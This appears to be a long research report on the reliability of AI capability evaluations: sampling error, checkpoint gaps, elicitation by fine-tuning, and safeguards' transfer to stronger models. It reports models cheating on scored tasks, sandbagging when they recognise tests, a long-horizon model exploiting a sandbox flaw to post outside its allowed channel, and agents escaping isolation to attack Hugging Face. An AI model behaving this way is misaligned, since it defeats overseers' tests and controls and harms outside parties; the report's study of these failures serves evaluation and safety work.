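For example, suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, with compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2. If the pace doubles to a hundredfold a year and compute still contributes 3.2, algorithms must contribute about 32. A developer that uses the same amount of compute as last year would then expect 3.2 times the effective compute but get about 32 times. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points to the index score, the new model will score 15 points above the forecast, which is a full year of progress at the old rate.

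The developer can reduce this error by rerunning its small experiments with the latest methods. A regulator with a fixed compute limit has a harder problem. In this example, it would have to divide the limit by 32 every year, instead of by 3.2, to keep it at the same level of capability. The factor would be about 6 if the true acceleration were 1.3 times, and about 316 if it were 3 times.

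## How large the measurement error is

In the worked example, a developer landed in the useful range 74% of the time with a standard error of 2 points, but only 19% of the time with a standard error of 4 points. Errors in real tests range from a fraction of a point to so large that a model could be well below a threshold or far above it.

### Too few questions

The n questions in a test are a sample of all the questions the evaluators could have asked. If a model answers a share p of them correctly, the standard error of that share is

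√(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of such samples, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. A score of 50% on 50 tasks therefore has a margin of about 14 points either way, and the same score on 1,000 tasks has a margin of about 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, which is affordable for school maths but not for hacking. Chris Canal quotes $50,000 to $100,000 for one serious unpublished flaw, so 1,000 of them would cost $50 million to $100 million.

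GPQA Diamond, the science test on which the large K2 model improved during mid-training, has 198 questions. If the K2 Team asked each question once, each score had a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two scores had a standard error of about 4 points. In that case, the rise from 70.7% to 78.0% between the first two stages could have been luck. The total rise from 70.7% to 84.9% is very unlikely to have been luck, because it is about three and a half standard errors.

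The formula fails when a model never succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. A better method is to rule out the true rates that would make such a result very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in 100 independent attempts is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A hundred failures are therefore consistent with a true rate near 3%, and a model with a true rate of 1% will fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after n straight failures is 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

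### Related questions and repeated attempts

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one problem into many languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong together, so each extra question adds less information than a fresh one would. For groups of m questions whose scores have a correlation of r within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of

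√(1 + (m − 1)r)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points by the simple formula and 1.34 after he allowed for grouping by passage, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, the error grew by a factor of 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem. On another reading test it grew by only 10%.

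A hacking test could easily have the same weakness. If it had ten tasks on each of 20 programs, with the same correlation as MGSM, the margin of error at a score of 50% would be 13 points instead of the 7 that the simple formula gives for 200 tasks.

Asking each question several times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With 50 such questions, repeated attempts could therefore shrink the margin of error from 14 points to 8 at best.

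Miller advises evaluators not to reduce noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so repeating a question adds no information, and the model always fails a question it would otherwise get right 49% of the time.

Comparing two models question by question is a better way to gain precision. The same questions are usually hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Even so, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points 80% of the time. (He states a correlation of one half between the two models' scores, but the variance he uses corresponds to one third. With one half, about 730 questions would be enough.) With 198 questions and one attempt at each, the test could reliably detect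 only differences of about 13 points or more.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

A model also changes from one checkpoint to the next during training, and some of these changes don't improve it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied these fluctuations in *Signal and Noise*, using 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They define noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints, divided by the average score. Measuring it takes only one training run.

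To check that this measure reflects other kinds of randomness, they trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten differing only in their initial parameters and ten only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks whose scores were noisy across final checkpoints also tended to give these models different scores.

Over the last 30 checkpoints of one such model, ARC Challenge scores varied within a range of 1.7 points. If the variation was random, its standard deviation was about 0.4 points, well below the sampling error of most tests. But these scores come from a multiple-choice test at the end of a run. Scores can fluctuate far more in the middle of a run. At one K2 checkpoint, for example, a score dropped 28 points.

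Noise matters most when a developer compares models with similar scores. Heineman and colleagues therefore also measured signal, the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. They ranked 25 sets of training data using small models, then checked whether models with 1 billion parameters ranked them in the same order. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well the two rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise predicted this agreement well on its own.

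Noise also limits the accuracy of forecasts. When the researchers used smaller models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, forecast errors tended to be larger on benchmarks with noisier scores at the final checkpoints. They suggest that if a forecast's error is smaller than the differences between neighbouring checkpoints' scores, the extra accuracy is luck.

One remedy is to average several checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for the small models in their forecasts, the forecast error fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K it fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. Another remedy is to measure the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, instead of the share the model gets right. On one set of maths problems this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 89 and cut the forecast error from 11.9% to 1.9%. But the developer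 is then forecasting how well the model will predict a written solution, which is different from how many problems it will solve.

Averaging makes a sudden real gain harder to notice, which is a safety risk. An average of five checkpoints would have reduced the K2 drop from 28 points to about 6, but it would also shrink the first sign of such a gain to a fifth of its size. A developer can use averages to follow the trend and still retest any single checkpoint with an unusually high score.

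### Faulty and exhausted tests

The errors described so far come from chance, but a test can also be wrong in the same way every time. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors are harmless, so a perfect model could still have scored above 58% on the original version. But where the answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure no matter how many times the model is tested.

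Such faults matter most near the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong. A model that can solve 90% of the problems will score 85.5%, and one that can solve 99% will score about 94%. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its measured failure rate is about two fifths of the first model's.

Checking a benchmark's noisiest subjects may help evaluators find faulty questions. An earlier review had found 20 subjects within MMLU where at least 5% of the questions were wrong. Heineman and colleagues report that ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would have produced an overlap of about seven, and the result is only weak evidence that noise indicates faulty questions. Heineman and colleagues also found that 16 well-chosen subjects distinguished models better than the full test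 did. Selecting subjects this way is risky for a developer testing for dangerous knowledge, because the discarded subjects may include the ones that cover it.

A test can also be too easy. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to replace a benchmark once it no longer separates better models from weaker ones, but harder tasks take time to write. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of that name, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have reached their ceiling. A score at the ceiling gives only a lower bound on a model's ability.

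METR's time horizons are imprecise for models near the ceiling of its task set. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, that estimate depends on a few hard tasks or is longer than any task in the set. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that METR's 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Even with the new tasks, METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours.

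If time horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are about 11 months of progress apart. The developer who wanted stronger safeguards in place at 40 hours would have no cause for alarm at the lower end, even if it checked only every six months, but at the upper end the model would already be past the limit. Running the same tasks again would barely narrow the interval, so METR would need more tasks that take people several days or weeks.

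METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about 18 months of progress at the same rate of growth.

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt rests on a different assumption. Counting it as a failure is right if the model could not have done the task honestly, but understates the model's ability if it could have and took the shortcut because it was easier. Counting every cheating attempt as a success overstates the model's ability if it could not have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out works only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. Evaluators can check whether the model can do a particular task honestly by closing the loophole and running the task again. They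 should still record that the model found the loophole, because a model that can defeat a scoring program may also be able to defeat a monitor.

### The same model with different software

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. A harness is the software that passes the task to the model, stores its earlier work and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

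The 37-point gap is more than twice the sampling margin on a test of only 50 tasks. Both scores are correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it rules out software differences as an explanation for the result. The higher score is a better guide to whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because a capability level includes what the model can do with good tools. A developer with a threshold of 80% that tested only with the standard harness would have concluded that Astra was safely below it.

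Prompt wording causes the same problem on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for the same knowledge in several ways and repeating the test with varied prompts, so that a score does not depend on one choice of words. But if evaluators report only the average over those prompts, they may hide the prompt that works best, which a determined user would look for.

### A threshold inside the error bar

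These errors affect any rule that depends on a single number, such as Anthropic's twofold threshold for AI-driven progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches that threshold, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic has no direct test for such a speed-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

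By August Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR's figure from one indicator was 1.97. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and considered it plausible that the models of 15 July were already over the threshold.

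Nobody can measure such a speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Doing so with 95% confidence would require a standard error of about 0.015. METR's later estimate from AECI scores was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.33, more than 20 times too large. If the error fell with the square root of the amount of data, reaching 0.015 would take over 400 times as much data, and Anthropic finishes a new leading model only every month or two. If METR's interval is read as a probability range, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

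The verdict therefore depends on whether someone has to show that the true value is below two or that it has reached two. If later intervals had the same proportions, a company that acted as soon as the upper end reached two would act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waited for the lower end to reach two would act at about 2.5. Every estimate that Anthropic and METR published in the autumn falls between those figures. The estimates rose from "at least" 1.5 to about 1.9 within about six weeks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

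More data would not remove every doubt, because the definition is ambiguous. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.8. Whether the company has crossed the threshold then depends on whether the rule applies to the total acceleration or only to AI's part of it. Indicators can also disagree. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 gained only 1.5 points on AECI but made a big jump on a test of how far it could substitute for researchers. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also revised the threshold between its two reports.

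Sam McCandlish of Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat. That describes the evidence fairly, but the uncertainty is also a reason to write the rule differently. A company could name the indicator and the baseline in advance, and treat the threshold as crossed unless the upper end of the interval is below it. This rule would still trigger at a somewhat arbitrary moment, but outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

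### Which errors shrink with more testing

The table ranks the errors roughly by size. The ranking cannot be exact, because some are in points and others are ratios.

| Source of error | Size in the example | Does more of the same testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of attempts that involve cheating | 24 times between the lowest and highest time horizon | No. Evaluators must close the loopholes |
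| Choice of harness | 37 points | No. Evaluators must try better software |
| Too few long tasks | 6.5 times between the ends of the interval | Hardly. They need longer tasks |
| Growth rate estimated from few models | 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate | Only slowly, as developers finish new models |
| Small sample | 14 points either way on 50 tasks | Yes, with new tasks. Repeats help up to a point |
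| Related questions | Up to 3 times the simple standard error | Only with new groups of questions |
| Wrong answer keys | About 5 points if 5% are wrong | No. Someone must correct them |
| Checkpoint noise late in training | About 0.4 points | Yes, by averaging checkpoints |

The errors that developers can most easily reduce are mostly the smaller ones. Independent margins of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest has the most effect on the total. If sampling contributes a 14-point margin and checkpoint noise a 1-point margin, the total is 14.04 points, and removing the checkpoint noise would only reduce it to 14.

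More testing can even make matters worse if a hidden error always points the same way. The developer in the earlier example accepts a 1% risk of ending above 100 points and has a standard error of 2, so it aims for 95.35. If its tests also understate the model by 2 points, perhaps because of a poor harness, the model ends up at 97.35 on average, and the risk of overshooting is about 9%. Suppose the developer then runs many more tests and halves its standard error to 1. Because its estimate looks more precise, it raises its target to 97.67. The model now ends up at 99.67 on average, and the risk of overshooting rises to 37%.

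## How far a training checkpoint understates the finished system

A checkpoint usually scores below the finished system, and repeating the test neither reveals nor closes the gap. A developer who uses checkpoint scores to decide whether to continue training therefore has to estimate this gap as well as the random error.

### What a raw checkpoint lacks

A model that has only been pretrained can respond to an exam question with three more questions, even if it has learned the answer, because exam papers usually follow one question with another. It has also had little training in reasoning at length or using tools, so it may fail a hacking task at the first command even if its training data included a great deal about hacking.

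Post-training supplies these skills, and it can also add abilities the checkpoint lacks entirely. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely, from creation, which extends that reach. The training method alone does not show which has happened. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced, while RL that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour it already had.

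With enough effort, a developer can bring out and measure the abilities a checkpoint already has, but has to forecast the ones that later training will create.

Raw scores can even rank models in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues found that models pretrained with more compute often scored lower than those pretrained with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. A checkpoint's raw score can therefore fall even as the score it could reach after post-training rises.

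### Standing in for the missing training

Developers can partly make up for what a checkpoint lacks compared with the finished system. The simplest way is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that giving every checkpoint the same short round of general post-training helps more and makes the results easier to compare.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to test for dangerous abilities. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse requests, and use the same model to test many abilities. Or they can fine-tune a model on each dangerous task separately.

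Testers can also allow many attempts. A checkpoint that solves a task 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts. The higher figure reflects real use only if the user can recognise a success, as an attacker can when a break-in works.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compiles the costs of such techniques from earlier research. The figures are old, but they show how the costs differ between techniques.

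| Technique | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Reasoning step by step | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | About 0.01% | No increase |
| Training to follow instructions | About 0.3% | No increase |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | None | About 80 times |
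| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Even fine-tuning that uses little compute adds up if the developer repeats it at every checkpoint. The K2 Team kept about 47 checkpoints from the second half of its largest model's pretraining. Fine-tuning each one with 1% of the pretraining compute would have taken nearly half as much compute as pretraining. At 0.1% each, the total would have been about 5% of the pretraining compute.

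Time also limits how thoroughly developers can test a checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated comparisons take days, while closer tests of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days, so two weeks of tests on one checkpoint would have lasted more than a third of the run.

A poor choice of fine-tuning data can make a checkpoint look less capable than it is. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models can do worse after training on long chains of reasoning, or on a much larger model's solutions, than after training on simpler material. The problem was generally greater for models that had only been pretrained than for instruction-tuned versions. This problem may not affect frontier models, but it is a reason to try several kinds of data before concluding that a checkpoint lacks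 an ability.

### Post-training gains as equivalent compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve scores on different tests, so they converted each improvement into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score, and a technique raises that score. The next step is to estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. Then

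compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

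Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures together show the typical size of the benefit.

These gains were large for safety policies based on effective compute. Anthropic's former buffer was a factor of six, so a technique equivalent to using 20 times as much compute could have taken a model from safely below a threshold to well above it, at least in the skills the technique improved.

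Some of the largest gains are harder to interpret, because a gain can be large when extra pretraining does little for the skill. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, and none on many other language tests. Suppose a technique adds 7 points to a score. If ten times as much pretraining compute adds 10 points, matching the technique would take 10^0.7 times as much compute, a gain of about 5. If ten times as much compute adds only 2 points, the same 7 points are a gain of 10^3.5, or about 3,200.

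Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much a new technique would add to a finished system today. The figures are more relevant to a raw checkpoint, which lacks most of the techniques. But multiplying the gains together is not a reliable way to estimate their total effect, because it was unclear how much the techniques would achieve together or how their effects would change with scale.

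The gains can still be large in more recent models. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with almost the same pretraining loss. If ten times as much effective compute adds 15 points, as hypothetically assumed earlier, that difference would be equivalent to about 29 times as much effective compute. It includes the effects of both RL and longer reasoning at the time of use, which the published scores do not separate.

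### How little training an existing ability needs

A very small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to bring out an ability the checkpoint already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compared pretrained models with versions that had all their parameters fine-tuned, then repeated the fine-tuning on only a few randomly chosen parameters.

Changing 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fine-tuned version 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%, and recovering 95% would mean 77%. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve as the number of changed parameters increased. The pattern held across several kinds of task and model, including reasoning models.

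*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much a model has to learn instead of how many parameters change. It uses excess description length, which is the amount of information from the fine-tuning data that also helps the model with new examples. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the definitions and proofs behind the measure.

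A developer could test whether a checkpoint already has an ability by fine-tuning it on one example, then ten, then a thousand. If the score rises sharply after a few examples, the model probably had the ability already, and outsiders with little money could bring it out too. If the score rises only after thousands, the fine-tuning is probably teaching the model something new.

Both results concern the gap between a model and its fine-tuned version. A finished system may also have been through a long RL run, and neither result shows that a few examples can substitute for that training.

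### Gaps in published scores

The table compares scores for the same model before and after more training, or with different test methods.

| Model and test | What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest K2 model, science questions | Later stages of mid-training | 70.7% | 84.9% |
| Largest K2 model, command-line tasks | Post-training | 37.8% | 70.2% |
| o1-preview, school-level hacking challenges | From near-final to final version | 26.7% | 43.0% |
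| o1-preview, professional hacking challenges | From near-final to final version | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, interactive puzzles | Software around the model | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The o1-preview figures come from the September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which called the difference a "nontrivial uplift". The test allowed 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges, across three difficulty levels. Some of the difference could be luck, but it shows that a checkpoint from the very end of training can still score well below the released model.

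Test methods can matter just as much. In September, the final o1-preview solved none of the college-level challenges. In December, OpenAI (2024) reported that the same model scored 25% on them and explained that it had updated its evaluation method.

A developer might correct a checkpoint's score using its last model's improvement during post-training, but the estimate depends on how it measures that improvement. The K2 model gained 32 points on command-line tasks during post-training. If the next model scores 60% before post-training, adding 32 points gives 92%. The developer could instead scale the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. K2's odds rose from 0.61 to 2.36, a factor of about 3.9. Multiplying the next model's odds of 1.5 by that factor gives 5.8, or a score of 85%. Both estimates assume that the next model gets the same post-training, and both will probably be too low if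 the developer adds more RL.

### The near-final tests of o1

OpenAI released the full o1 model on 5 December 2024. Its system card reported tests for dangerous abilities that the company had run on a near-final checkpoint. Readers were puzzled because o1 scored lower than the older o1-preview on several tests. On the college-level hacking challenges, for example, o1 scored 13% and o1-preview scored 25%.

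Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* includes a reaction from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon said that the tested checkpoint did not follow instructions as well as the released model, and that the release was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz objected that a safety document labelled as describing o1 largely reported tests of a weaker model.

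On 19 December, OpenAI added to the card that the changes after the near-final checkpoint had improved formatting and instruction following, and that the base model was the same. It said it had determined that the earlier results still applied. NBC Los Angeles later reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the late changes would not have caused significant jumps in intelligence or reasoning, but admitted that OpenAI had missed a chance to explain the difference more clearly.

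OpenAI's figures weaken this argument. The December card attributes o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. If instruction following can explain a 12-point gap between two models, improving it could also raise one model's score. Three months earlier, OpenAI had also measured a 16-point difference between near-final and final versions of o1-preview.

In OpenAI's favour, it ran the tests to establish a risk level, and a moderate rise in the scores might not have changed that level. The final o1-preview did better than the near-final o1 at all three levels of hacking challenge, but its cybersecurity rating was still "low". Even so, OpenAI could have rerun the automated challenges on the release version and published the difference, which would have been much more convincing than an assurance that it was small.

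The card described the results as a lower bound on potential risk. thezvi replies that a developer deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. When METR tested an earlier o1 checkpoint, it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 40% of tasks could score up to 82% if all its spurious failures were fixed.

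OpenAI's testing of checkpoints in place of final models was not limited to o1. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report, cites a former technical employee who considers this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. According to the report, OpenAI had also fine-tuned only older, less capable models to test for misuse. Tests of the newer models could therefore understate their capability because they missed both the final training and the fine-tuning.

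### When a model recognises a test

Late checkpoints are closer to the finished system, but they may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which would make their scores less reliable.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, reports that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated its results. In one experimental RL run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, the rate at which the model showed such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. The tests looked for covert misbehaviour, so the figures do not show that the model hid any abilities.

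Newer figures from open models are much lower. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 responses from each of six models to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. Most of the signs in the other responses were weak or ambiguous, and at most 0.2% of responses showed clear recognition.

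The researchers also compared training stages of Olmo-3 7B, a small open model. The share of responses with any sign that the model recognised a test was 0.5% after pretraining, 3.7% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 2.5% after training on preferences between answers. Only ambiguous signs became more common, while clear recognition stayed at a few responses in a thousand. These models and prompts differ greatly from those in the Apollo study, so the lower figures do not show that the problem has shrunk. Both studies could also miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

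In the worst case, a model's test scores could fall while its capability improves. Suppose a model deliberately fails every test it recognises, and it recognises easy and hard tasks equally often. Early in the run, its true success rate is 60% and it recognises 2% of tests, so it scores about 59%. Later, its true success rate is 70%, but it recognises 20.6% of tests and scores about 56%. The developer would see a fall of 3 points although the model had improved by 10.

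There is no evidence that this happened in the RL run, but the possibility makes a low score late in training weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. A high score is still good evidence of ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider more thorough tests when a score is unexpectedly low. At the time of its report, the Forum did not yet regard deliberate underperformance by models acting on their own as a significant risk, though some developers were already checking answers against each other and studying the models' reasoning for signs of it.

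### Whether fine-tuning gives an upper bound

Fine-tuning is the most promising response to both problems, because it can bring out abilities that a model does not show when asked. To test it, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know the true level of. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover their full ability without it. One model with 7 billion parameters had learned to imitate a much weaker model's code when the password was missing. Fine-tuning it on a few good demonstrations recovered most of its coding ability, and so did reinforcement learning.

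*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared more methods on models of this type. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model solved examples or writing the beginning of its answer worked fairly well, while directly altering its internal activity was ineffective.

These results make a failed test much more informative when it follows serious fine-tuning. Together with the evidence that existing abilities need very little training to appear, they suggest that a checkpoint that still fails probably lacks the ability in an easily accessible form. This gives a usable upper bound for some decisions, such as whether an amateur with a small budget could bring out a dangerous skill in that version of the model. The bound is not proven, because the researchers hid the abilities themselves, and an ability that a model hides without being trained to may be harder to recover.

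The bound also depends on having demonstrations to train on or a way to score the model's attempts. For hacking, developers can fine-tune the model on solved challenges or use RL with automatic scoring. But they have no good demonstrations of a task that nobody can do, and no safe way to score attempts at making a real weapon. RL may also fail on a skill that the checkpoint almost never uses, because it needs occasional successes to reward.

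Even a sound upper bound on the checkpoint's capability does not apply to the finished system if the remaining training creates new abilities. A short fine-tune before a long RL run is therefore weak evidence about what the model will be able to do afterward. The developer can get better evidence by repeating the fine-tuning during the RL run and on the final version.

Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden abilities long after it became available. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that testers match the effort a realistic attacker could make, leave room for better techniques, and possibly treat the result as valid only for a limited time. A developer following this advice could state the budget, data and tools behind each negative result and the date by which it will repeat the test.

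## Whether safeguards tested on weaker models hold for stronger ones

Testing safeguards on a limited model or an early checkpoint helps a developer prepare for the stronger model it will train next only if safeguards that hold against the weaker model also hold against the stronger one. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI, which spent much of 2026 training more capable models while rebuilding the safeguards around them.

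### Reasons to expect results to carry over

Some safeguards do not depend on the model's cooperation. If a computing cluster really has no route to the internet, neither a weak model nor a strong one can reach the internet from it, and a switch that cuts off a model's output works whether or not the model would stop when told to. Testing such a safeguard mainly tests the equipment, so there is good reason to expect the result to hold for stronger models.

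Developers have to rebuild and remeasure the safeguards they train into a model for each new model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and the stronger Astra refused 91.5%. Astra did better because OpenAI had changed its training, and no one could have predicted this result from Sol's score.

Checkpoints from the same run are closer stand-ins for the final model than older products are. They share its design and much of its training, so they probably behave similarly in many ways. The stepwise approach described earlier also helps, because each new model is only slightly stronger than the last.

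Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 serious attempts by today's model to get around it, and each step in capability triples that rate. After one step it fails three times in 1,000, which may be tolerable, but after five steps it fails 243 times, or about one time in four. A developer can see this rise by retesting after every step, but not by relying on the original test.

### How a new ability can undo an old test

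Safeguards tested on weaker models may not hold for a stronger one, because it may fail in a way that they never did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they ran, but the new model often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted them on a public website.

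Earlier models had given up on that step, so their good record was partly due to low persistence and was weak evidence that the sandbox was strong.

The same model also exposed a design flaw in OpenAI's controls, which mostly checked one action at a time. That had worked for assistants that did short tasks, but over a long task, every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on them, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task.

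OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But the model did not always misbehave the same way the second time, so the replay was only a rough comparison.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The research model came from a group of RL runs that began in May and June. OpenAI switched off some safeguards during the test so that the scores would reflect what the models could do.

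Agents that were supposed to be isolated began to communicate. They escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened and has since deactivated the research model.

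OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". But it was still measuring how capable the research model was while relying on the enclosure to contain it.

Capability, alignment and security all contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents used a previously unknown software bug to escape, which took real skill. They also attacked a company unrelated to their task, which is a failure of alignment. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

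Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident shows what happens without those safeguards more than how a tested safeguard fails against a stronger model. The exception is the isolation, which was in place and failed.

### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

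The evidence came from tests over the previous few days and from expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, 25 days later, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

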